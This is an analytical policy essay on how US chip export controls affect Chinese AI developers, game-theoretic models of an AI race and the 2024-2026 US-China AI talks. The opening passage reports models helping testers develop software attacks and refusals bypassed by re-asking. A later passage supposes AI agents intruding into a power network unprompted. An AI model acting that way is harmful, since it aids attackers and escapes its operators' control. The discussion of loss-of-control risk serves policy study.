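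There is little evidence of caution inside the companies. According to scaling01, Moonshot published results on 35 tests when it launched Kimi K3, but none covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or any other safety risk. British and American government testers found that K3 complied when they asked it to help develop ways to attack software. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again.

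Scarce compute doesn't explain why a developer would skip tests like these, because a company that can train a frontier model has enough chips to test whether it will help a hacker. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one run of a simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Building the test does take scarce expertise, though, and training a model to resist misuse takes more compute than testing it.

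Scarcity could affect safety work indirectly, by making further delay riskier for developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. Ivan Su of the financial research firm Morningstar says in the Hindustan Times article on the new controls that for such companies "stalling out is an existential risk". A company whose model is already six months late has a strong reason not to delay it another month for testing. Staff time may also be short. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in January that "just meeting delivery demands" took up most of his team's resources, but he was comparing his team's research with OpenAI's and did not mention safety. No published account shows a Chinese company cutting safety tests because it lacked chips.

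The shortage may also encourage companies to release models openly. A developer with few chips cannot serve many users, but if it publishes the weights, other companies will run the model on their own hardware. Bresnick writes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models "a platform to spread". The limit on remote access applies to Chinese customers, so it does not affect an American company that runs a downloaded model. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, says in ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected* that open release also lets Chinese developers enlist people around the world to improve and test their models.

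When a developer releases a model's weights, outside testers may find faults it missed, but it cannot recall the copies, watch for misuse or ban a dangerous user. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards. If compute scarcity leads to more open releases, it delays dangerous capabilities but makes them harder to control once they arrive.

It is unclear how much compute scarcity explains Chinese developers' open releases. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with an open one, Epoch AI notes, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards keeping more of its models closed. Meta, which has far more chips than any Chinese start-up, has also released open models. A severe shortage might even push companies towards closed models, since these are easier to charge for and chips cost money.

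Developers who lack chips also work harder on efficiency, and that can spread risk. DeepSeek has published methods for training larger models on fewer chips, and Western researchers have adopted some of them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that even research meant to make models easier to understand has sometimes led to more efficient designs. The resulting systems are "no safer", but developers with less hardware can build them. Each such improvement lowers the compute anyone needs to reach a dangerous capability.

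Compute scarcity has moved some Chinese work away from frontier AI. Mint reports that the controls have dissuaded many companies from pursuing the most advanced AI, which needs huge amounts of compute, and that these companies are applying AI to everyday uses instead. Chan told a House committee in written testimony that China was concentrating on efficiency, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. He attributed this to Beijing's priorities as well as limited compute and capital, so more chips might not reverse it. The new rule has hardly affected companies that build applications. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told AFP that very few of them train their own models, and that those that do can manage without the best chips.

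This shift reduces the danger that a Chinese company will be the first to build a system nobody can control. It does little to reduce the risks of using existing models widely, such as agents that act on faulty instructions in a bank or a power company. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate that Global Times cites, and domestic chips can already handle much of the inference this use requires.

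Scarcity therefore limits the size of the models that Chinese developers can train and the number of copies they can run, and it delays when they reach a given capability. It does not change what they intend to build or require them to take precautions. Moonshot's Kimi K4 may soon provide a small test of whether a developer uses the delay to reduce risk. If K4 comes out in mid-2027 instead of January, the company will have had about six extra months. If Moonshot releases it with published tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards that are hard to remove, the company will have used some of that time as advocates of a pause would want. If K4 behaves as K3 did, the shortage will only have postponed the same risk.

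## How scarcity changes each side's interest in a bargain

A chip shortage slows Chinese developers, and it might also make Beijing more willing to accept limits on AI. If China is unlikely to build the most powerful AI first, it has more to gain than the United States does from an agreement that neither country will build it, so it should welcome one.

But Washington also has to want the agreement, and a shortage that worsens China's odds improves America's. A small model can show how these effects interact. Its numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

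### The follower's choice

Suppose a leader and a follower each decide whether to race to build a very powerful AI system or to hold back. If both race, the follower wins with probability *p*. If only one races, that side wins for certain. Winning adds *V* to a side's payoff and losing subtracts *D*. A race can also end in catastrophe, such as a system that nobody can control, which subtracts *K* from each side's payoff. The probability of catastrophe is *r* if both race and *s* if only one does, and *r* is higher than *s* because haste leaves less time for precautions. If neither races, both payoffs are 0.

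When the leader is racing, a follower that also races can expect *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *rK*. A follower that holds back is sure to lose but faces a smaller risk of catastrophe, so it expects −*D* − *sK*. Racing is the better choice when

*p*(*V* + *D*) > (*r* − *s*)*K*

The left side is what the follower gains from having a chance to win, and the right side is the extra danger it creates by joining the race.

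Suppose *V* and *D* are each 100, *K* is 400, *r* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1, so the extra danger comes to 40. With plenty of chips, the follower might have a 40% chance of winning. The left side is then 80, which is more than 40, so the follower races. If chip controls cut its chance of winning to 10%, the left side falls to 20 and the follower holds back.

This restraint is forced and would end if the controls ended, but the follower would still have an interest in a mutual agreement. Even at *p* = 0.4, the follower's expected payoff is −100 if both sides race and 0 if neither does.

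In these terms, the hardening argument is that the controls also raise *D* by making defeat look worse to the follower. At *p* = 0.1, the follower races again once *D* passes 300, when defeat seems three times as bad as before and three-quarters as bad as catastrophe. That is a big change, but a much smaller one is enough if the follower thinks AI is less dangerous. If it believes a second racer adds only five percentage points to the risk instead of ten, any increase in *D* above 100 restarts the race. TC260's warnings about loss of control suggest that some Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but they don't show how those officials would weigh it against losing to the United States.

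Officials in any country might misjudge the risk of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

But a higher *D* also gives the follower more to gain if both sides stop. With *D* at 350 and *p* at 0.1, it expects −385 if both race. A greater fear of defeat can therefore explain why Beijing would race harder, but not why it would refuse limits. Beijing would refuse them only if it saw the agreement itself as a partial defeat, worth much less than 0. That is more likely with a freeze that keeps China behind than with a ceiling it has the chips to reach.

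*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found a similar tension between a rival's weakness and its hostility. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much each team minds a rival's success, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

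If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake a leader this careful, the follower would have to take so much extra risk that winning would be no better for it than losing.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. If chip controls double the lead, the risk falls to 20%. If they also double the enmity, it returns to 60%. The controls therefore reduce the risk only if they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase the enmity.

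### Why the leader loses interest

The table shows what each side can expect in the small model if the follower has a 40% or a 10% chance of winning. Changing that chance affects only the results of a race between the two sides.

| Who races | Leader at *p* = 0.4 | Follower at *p* = 0.4 | Leader at *p* = 0.1 | Follower at *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −60 | −100 | 0 | −160 |
| Only the leader | 60 | −140 | 60 | −140 |
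| Only the follower | −140 | 60 | −140 | 60 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *p* = 0.4 the follower will race, so the leader can expect −60 without a deal. If both stop, the leader gets 0, a gain of 60. At *p* = 0.1 the follower would not race, so the leader would get 60 by racing alone, and a deal would leave it 60 worse off. Even if the follower did race at those odds, the leader could expect 0, the same as from a deal.

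Scarcity therefore raises the follower's gain from a deal to 140, up from 100, while the leader goes from gaining 60 to losing 60. The leader stops wanting a deal at *p* = 0.2, where the follower gives up the race. Just above that point, the leader expects about −20 from racing and would prefer that both sides stop. In this model, controls can make the follower want a deal more without making the leader unwilling, but only while the follower remains a serious competitor.

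Below that point, the follower could still get a deal by compensating the leader. The follower gains 140 from the deal and the leader loses 60, so compensation worth between 60 and 140 would leave both better off. Beijing could offer concessions on trade or rare earths in addition to limits on its own AI.

President Trump has behaved much like the leader at *p* = 0.1. In September 2026 he and Xi agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). More chips for China might not change his mind, because a close race might make him even less willing to slow American companies, and he may dislike regulation for other reasons.

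### Why an unverified deal would break

Each side gets 0 if both keep a deal. If one secretly races while the other keeps the deal, the cheater gets 60 and the deceived side gets −140. If neither can check on the other, each has reason to cheat and to expect the other to cheat. At *p* = 0.4 this is a prisoner's dilemma: they would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

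Inspection can remove the temptation to cheat if discovery ends the deal before either side has gained an advantage. In that case, at *p* = 0.4, a leader caught cheating gets −60, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 50%. A follower caught cheating gets −100, so a 37.5% chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

At *p* = 0.1 the follower is even easier to deter, because a 30% chance of being caught is enough. But inspection alone cannot deter the leader, because a follower that discovers the leader is racing does best to stay out, and the leader still gets 60. If China were very short of chips, it could catch the United States breaking an agreement and have no good way to punish it within AI, so it would need some other threat, such as cutting off rare earths. Beijing might therefore distrust an agreement made under severe scarcity, even with excellent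 inspection.

The model overstates how much a follower short of chips could gain by cheating, because it assumes that whoever races alone will win. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute might need ten months to two years just to match the rival's current AI models. That delay would give inspectors time to notice the cheating and the leader time to respond. Washington therefore has a reason to keep some controls in place during an agreement, but the controls would also weaken Beijing's ability to respond to American cheating.

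Inspection has a further drawback in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where more information makes a race more dangerous. With two teams at maximum enmity and capabilities spread between 0 and 0.9, the average chance of disaster rises from 55% when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, to 70% when both teams know both, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Governments that reveal how capable their models are without agreeing to limit them could therefore speed up the race. The talks planned between Washington and Beijing carry less of this risk, since they are meant to cover methods of testing models. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can also do harm, by preventing the trust an agreement needs.

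### A race or a stag hunt

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think the usual view of the contest as a race is wrong. They compare the contest to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to go after rabbits will do the same, so the group can settle into hunting either one.

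The small model becomes a stag hunt when even racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, which requires *sK* to be greater than *V*. If *K* is 800 and *s* is 0.15, a country that races alone expects 100 − 120, or −20, so neither side would break a deal that it trusted the other to keep. At *p* = 0.4, however, each would still race if it expected the other to, so fear could keep both racing.

In a stag hunt, scarcity helps both sides hold back, even without a signed agreement. At *p* = 0.1, the follower holds back whatever the leader does. The leader then has no rival to fear and would lose 20 by racing alone, so it does best to hold back too.

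China's chip shortage can therefore make restraint either more or less likely, depending on how dangerous the leading country thinks its own AI is. A government that considers its AI safe enough to race ahead alone will use China's weakness to do so, while one that fears its own systems can use that weakness to slow down, which is roughly what Amodei proposes. Trump's remarks suggest that his administration is closer to the first.

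Babic and Wong argue that countries race for things only one of them can have, whereas anyone can run DeepSeek's open models without depriving others of them. This is true of existing models, but it may not be true of the military or political advantage of building a far more powerful one first. The "stag" they describe, meaning the reward for cooperating, also includes commercial gains and avoiding both reckless military use of AI and escalation caused by mistaken fears. Their argument is good support for cooperating on these goals, but the two countries could do so without either accepting a limit on frontier models.

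### The case for negotiating from a lead

In May 2026, while Trump was visiting Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think the United States and China would be having "the same discussions" about AI "if they [the Chinese] were this far ahead of us", Domino Theory reports. He expected to start from American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

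Bessent's claim fits the model, in which the follower has more to gain from limits than the leader. But if China would see no reason to talk when ahead, the United States has little reason to accept limits while it leads. The talks he described also did not need an American lead to be worthwhile, because he said they should keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which both governments have reason to want.

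Anthropic made a fuller case the same week in *2028* (2026), a policy memo. The company argues that a close race would push developers in both countries to release models sooner and test them less, and that governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It says a large American lead would leave room for safety, improve the prospects for talks with Chinese experts and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

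In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a wider margin chooses more safety, which supports the point about a close race. But the model's leader judges the risk correctly and has every reason to avoid a disaster, while a real company may underestimate the danger. A lead over China also does not protect an American company from domestic competitors, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with one another if every Chinese developer dropped out. In the same model, with maximum enmity and the same range of capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 70% with two teams to 85% with five.

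Rendall and colleagues criticise an older version of the argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to make AI safe, and then build an international safety regime from a position of strength. They object that he assumed China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington could then impose its terms without unacceptable losses. He also assumed that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration would. Their doubt applies to Anthropic's plan too, because a lead makes it easier to be careful but nothing in the plan ensures that the leader will be.

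Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, wants tighter controls alongside any talks. He thinks Beijing sees Washington's interest in a dialogue as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. With a larger lead, he says, the United States could write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them, which would be closer to dictating terms than to trading limits. In the model, a follower with poor odds of winning the race might accept such terms because losing would be worse, but only if it believed the leader would observe them too.

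Paul Triolo objects that Anthropic does not explain how cooperation on safety could survive "sharper competitive denial". He thinks technical talks will become harder if Washington publicly describes Chinese AI as dependent on loopholes and theft. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who calls the export controls "an act of aggression", would consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. Domino Theory quotes both men. Neither they nor McGuire cites a case in which Beijing accepted or refused a limit on AI because of the controls.

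### Bargaining while China builds its own chips

If China's chipmakers improve, its odds will change, and so will the terms each side can demand. The political scientist James Fearon studied a related problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose a country has a 60% chance of winning a war over territory worth 100, and the war would cost each side 10. The country expects 50 from fighting and its opponent expects 30, so both would prefer any division that gives the first country between 50 and 70.

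Fearon identifies two main reasons why rational governments may fail to agree. They have private information about their strength and a motive to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

Outsiders can only estimate how short of chips China is. Beijing gains by understating the shortage, because a leader has more reason to make a deal with a follower that has a good chance of catching up. Anthropic notes that Chinese claims that the controls are futile come mostly from officials and state media, while company executives complain of a serious shortage. The executives may exaggerate the shortage if they hope to get more chips. Washington has a motive to overstate how long its lead will last.

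Commitments become harder to make as power shifts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a weaker side that must make concessions to a stronger one to avoid a fight until it grows stronger itself. Suppose the United States and China have 100 to divide this year and 100 next year. Washington could use its strength now to secure 75 in each year, or 150 in all, though the struggle would waste part of the rest. Beijing must offer at least 150 to prevent this. It can give at most 100 this year, so it must promise at least 50 next year.

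Suppose China is so much stronger by next year that Washington could then secure only 40. Beijing will then not want to give the 50 it promised. Washington foresees this, so it expects no more than 140 from the deal and uses its strength now, even though a reliable promise would have left both sides better off. If Washington could still secure 60 next year, it could believe the promise of 50. The bargain therefore fails only when the shift in power is large and fast.

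Applied to AI chips, the argument suggests that Washington should trade early if Chinese chipmaking is going to improve, because permission to buy American chips will be worth less each year. But Beijing has a reason to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that a rising state in Fearon's and Powell's models wants to keep the peace so that its power can continue to grow.

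Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, recommend an early deal on similar grounds. They think the controls have slowed China but won't stop it from eventually having very powerful AI. They argue that Washington should negotiate before Beijing fully mobilises its industry for AI development, and that the two countries will need a way to verify each other's commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power.

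Neither government could easily make a believable promise, though. Beijing might accept limits on AI in return for chips, then abandon those limits once Huawei could supply enough. Washington might stop the chips after Beijing had agreed to the limits, and it has cut off supply before, when it stopped H20 sales in April 2025. A later president could also reverse any policy that rests only on licences.

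Chips make the problem worse because delivering them changes the balance of power. Powell discusses disputes over things that affect later bargaining strength, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. A side that gives one up will be weaker when the next demand comes. Washington could stop future shipments to China, but it could not take back processors already installed there. If the two sides traded in small instalments, each would risk less at every step.

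Anthropic expects American leverage to grow. It cites an analysis of company plans that puts Huawei's total chip output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, Beijing should want a deal sooner than Washington does, because Washington can demand more later. But Huawei's output could still be enough for China to train the models it wants, even if it falls relative to Nvidia's. The American lead might widen while China's need for American chips shrank. Washington would then gain leverage from its models but lose some from its chips.

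A growing American lead would also give Beijing less reason to be patient. Monteiro and Debs mention Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weaker, rising states that fought even though standard models predict that such states will wait. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, about four months after Washington cut off its oil. A government may stop waiting if it thinks its rival is about to end its growth. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless AI programme. They think war would be more likely if the rival's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed.

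Powell argues that prizes that cannot be divided are another case of the commitment problem. Some people might expect bargaining over superintelligence to fail because the first country to build it would have such a prize. Two countries could agree in advance to share the benefits, whoever came first, but it would be hard to make the winner keep that promise once it was much stronger than the loser.

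### What the model leaves out

The race in the model has a single finish line. Anthropic rejects that picture in its memo and describes an ongoing contest over the quality of AI models, their use at home and their spread abroad. Second place would then be worth a good deal, especially to a country that could copy the leader within months. The follower is less inclined to race when it has less to lose from defeat. Both sides are also less inclined to cheat when the prize for winning is smaller.

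In the model, a country either races or stops, and *p* and *D* are independent. In practice, a government that fears defeat more may spend more to avoid it and so improve its odds. Brundage and Werner warn that if the Communist Party came to see American AI as a threat to its rule, Beijing might merge its AI companies into one national champion. They think it could also build data centres of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could. In April 2025, they did not believe that Chinese leaders saw American AI that way yet. If Chinese leaders ever do, the controls could raise *D* and eventually *p*.

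In the model, each country is also a single decision-maker with one estimate of the risk. In practice, Chinese developers may keep racing to win customers when their government would prefer a deal, and the American president may see less danger than the companies he would have to restrain. The two governments also bargain over tariffs, rare earths and Taiwan, so Beijing could accept a poor bargain on AI to get something it wanted more, or reject a good one over an unrelated dispute.

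China's import policy fits the model worst of all, because a country that was behind and hoped to win soon would not have turned away most of the licensed H200s. Beijing may be accepting worse odds now in exchange for better odds once China can make its own chips. Or it may not be trying to win this race, in which case the controls affect its interest in a deal much less than either the scarcity argument or the hardening argument implies.

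## What happened to AI talks when controls tightened or loosened

Washington has tightened its chip controls several times since 2022 and loosened them substantially once, when it allowed sales of the H200 to China. American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI during the same years. If the hardening argument is right, Beijing should have been least cooperative after a tightening and most cooperative after the loosening. The scarcity argument implies the opposite pattern, with Beijing most interested in limits on AI when Washington was restricting its chip supply.

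### Geneva, May 2024

The first official talks on AI followed a tightening of export controls. Three weeks after BIS published its October 2023 rules, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, while the rules were in force.

McGuire worked on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that the United States sent technical experts to the meeting who outlined the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. In its summary, China's foreign ministry said that its side had objected firmly to American restrictions on Chinese AI, but also that both delegations had explained how they saw the risks and what they were doing about them.

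McGuire takes Beijing's complaint about chips as evidence that it uses safety talks to seek technology. A supporter of the hardening argument could instead take it as evidence that the controls spoiled a useful meeting. The complaint doesn't show which reading is right, because a government would complain about chips whether it felt contained or simply wanted more of them.

The two governments held no second session under Biden. He and Xi did issue their statement on nuclear weapons six months after the first session, while the controls were still in force. In December 2024 Washington tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and memory chips. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which electronics and weapons makers need. Official AI talks did not resume until 2026.

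That gap is the best evidence in the record that tightening controls ends talks. However, Donald Trump replaced Biden seven weeks after the December rules, and his administration at first showed little interest in AI safety diplomacy, so the talks might have lapsed even without new controls.

### The H200 opening and the Beijing summit

The United States opened H200 sales to China in December 2025 and January 2026, but no quick agreement on AI followed. Beijing kept most of the chips out. By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, little cooperation had followed the 2024 nuclear statement, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

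At that summit, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called their discussions constructive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

A protocol of that kind could become a real limit, because keeping dangerous models from criminals or terrorists would mean restricting some open releases. Such restrictions would hurt Chinese companies more than their American rivals, since many of the best Chinese models are open. Neither government announced such a restriction.

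Looser chip controls may have made the summit friendlier, but the change had come four months earlier. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos only the month before the summit, which gave the Chinese government a reason to talk about AI regardless of which chips it could buy.

Shortly before the summit, McGuire described three ways to change Beijing's attitude to limits on AI. Washington could let China catch up and hope it kept its word. It could tighten the controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24, the option he recommends. Or it could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons before that crisis, but agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months of it.

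McGuire's recommendation is a version of the scarcity argument. He thinks that if China had fallen far behind and feared American AI, it would accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States. The Beijing summit did not test this, because Washington had not tightened the controls as he wanted. The agreement fits his point about shocks somewhat better, although Mythos was a warning rather than a disaster and the two leaders agreed only to talk.

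Two weeks later BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences for advanced chips. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a move to close a loophole. The next round of talks still took place.

### The Washington summit

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026 to discuss trade and AI, and called the meeting successful, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said this round of trade consultations included the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI. Other accounts apply that label only to the session planned for November, and none of them describes the Geneva talks as the first dialogue.

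Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House gave much the same account. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also committed to faster work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

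The incident channel deals with a danger that neither chip controls nor capability limits address directly. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network without instructions to do so, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington could reassure Beijing in such a case. A trusted channel would let American officials explain what had happened and help stop the agents.

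Both governments left most of the details open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line.

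Someone on the Chinese side of the negotiations blamed a lack of time and said the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary proposes that the two countries first agree on what counts as a serious risk or loss of control, then settle which incidents they must report, how soon, and what happens if one of them fails to do so. This would make the channel more than a way to communicate, but the countries would only have to report dangerous behaviour after it occurred, and developers could still build more powerful models.

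Official Chinese comments were warm. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway", said China was ready to continue exchanges, and asked for the United Nations to have a central role.

The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, so He and Bessent discuss AI in the same rounds as tariffs and farm goods. McGuire had advised Washington to keep export controls out of any AI dialogue, which is hard to do when the same officials handle both. The arrangement also makes the AI talks a poor measure of interest in AI safety, since they can continue simply because both governments want to keep talking about trade.

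### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two countries to use the next session to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control, and to create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA notes that he did not say whether the channel promised in September was already working.

BIS announced the remote-access rule five days later, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The agency's announcement, as quoted by WilmerHale, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Bessent's department was therefore responsible for both the AI talks and the new restriction, so Chinese officials could not easily dismiss the rule as an attempt by his rivals in Washington to wreck his diplomacy.

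China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. It asked Washington to settle the dispute through consultation but promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry was harsher. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law against companies in other countries. In these accounts, neither ministry threatened to leave the AI dialogue.

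Press reports up to the end of November include Beijing's threat but no countermeasure. Beijing did not say what countermeasures it would take, and it threatened them only if Washington "insisted". The rule's deadlines for public comments and for existing data centres fall in early 2027, so Beijing could reasonably wait to see how Washington enforces the rule before deciding that Washington has done so.

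China's truce with Washington on rare earths expires on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*, so Beijing could retaliate then by refusing to extend it. The suspension of China's 2024 ban on gallium and the other two materials lasts until November 2027. Meanwhile, Chinese and US officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November for their first farm trade talks under a new Board of Trade, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

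The new rule did not make the Shenzhen meeting noticeably less friendly. Ng's (2026) *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, an honour he had given no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two then talked for about an hour. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

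Bessent's claim has little support from the Chinese side. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, but no specific limits on military systems. Xi had already spoken of human control in similarly general terms in July. Bessent may have described a broad remark as a more definite promise, or Beijing may have made a real promise but preferred not to put it in writing.

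Even by Bessent's description, the agreement would be easy to keep. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would check. If a general approves an operation and software then selects every target, a human has still been involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, so a strict version of the rule would work against that aim.

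Trump's statements added to the uncertainty. He said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reports that he spoke of introducing some safety measures jointly with Xi, but he named none. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing the agenda and participant lists. On 24 November, a week after Beijing's threat, the Chinese news site Caixin still described it as due that month, alongside a commentary by Abiri, who wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. No account of the session has come to light, nor has any announcement of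 a postponement or cancellation.

### Comparing the episodes

The table sets out the six episodes, including the American tightening of December 2024.

| Episode | Chip controls | China's response | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Tighter since October 2023 | Objected to the controls but discussed AI risks | An exchange of views and no second session |
| Biden's last rules, from December 2024 | Tighter | Banned exports of three materials to the United States | No further official talks until 2026 |
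| H200 opening, December 2025 and January 2026 | Looser | Kept most of the chips out | No agreement for four months |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | H200 sales open to licensed buyers | Called the discussions constructive | A plan for an official dialogue |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | H200 sales still open; licence rule for foreign subsidiaries confirmed in May | Called the dialogue an "important pathway" | A dialogue and an incident channel, with few details |
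| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Tighter within the same week | Threatened countermeasures and asked for consultation | An unwritten understanding on military decisions, by Bessent's account |

Tighter controls did not reliably end talks. Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva talks soon after the October 2023 rules, and Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen in the same week as the remote-access rule. The one long break followed the December 2024 rules, but a new American president was also about to take office. The November dialogue could count as a second break if it turns out that Beijing refused to attend.

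The two summits held after the United States loosened controls on the H200 chip produced a forum and a communication channel, but no limits on the models that developers in either country may build. The forum and channel may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and officials who know each other may find it easier to negotiate limits later.

The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is the closest thing to restraint in the record. It limits how armies use AI, but not how capable the models are. McGuire predicted that the two countries would not willingly give up the advantages of AI in any military field except nuclear weapons. As explained so far, the Shenzhen understanding does not contradict him, because it does not require either army to give up anything useful.

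### Why the record proves little

The two arguments disagree about whether Beijing would accept limits on AI. Beijing did not accept a limit on capability in any of the six episodes, so comparing them cannot show what would lead it to accept one. The episodes differ only in how willing the two governments were to talk, which is weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept limits. A government can attend meetings to gain information or preserve a trade truce without intending to accept limits.

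The loosening also had much less effect than its legal terms suggest, because Chinese developers never received most of the H200s. The scarcity argument predicts that Beijing will lose interest in limits once those developers have enough chips, but the shortage remained after Washington changed its policy, so the loosening was not a good test of that prediction. The remote-access rule is not a good test yet either. The Shenzhen agreement came three days after the rule was published on a government website, too soon to reflect months of lost computing power, so at most it shows how Beijing reacted to the announcement.

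Washington also does not time its chip rules at random. Trump opened H200 sales after meeting Xi in 2025, so better relations may have led to both the sales and the later talks.

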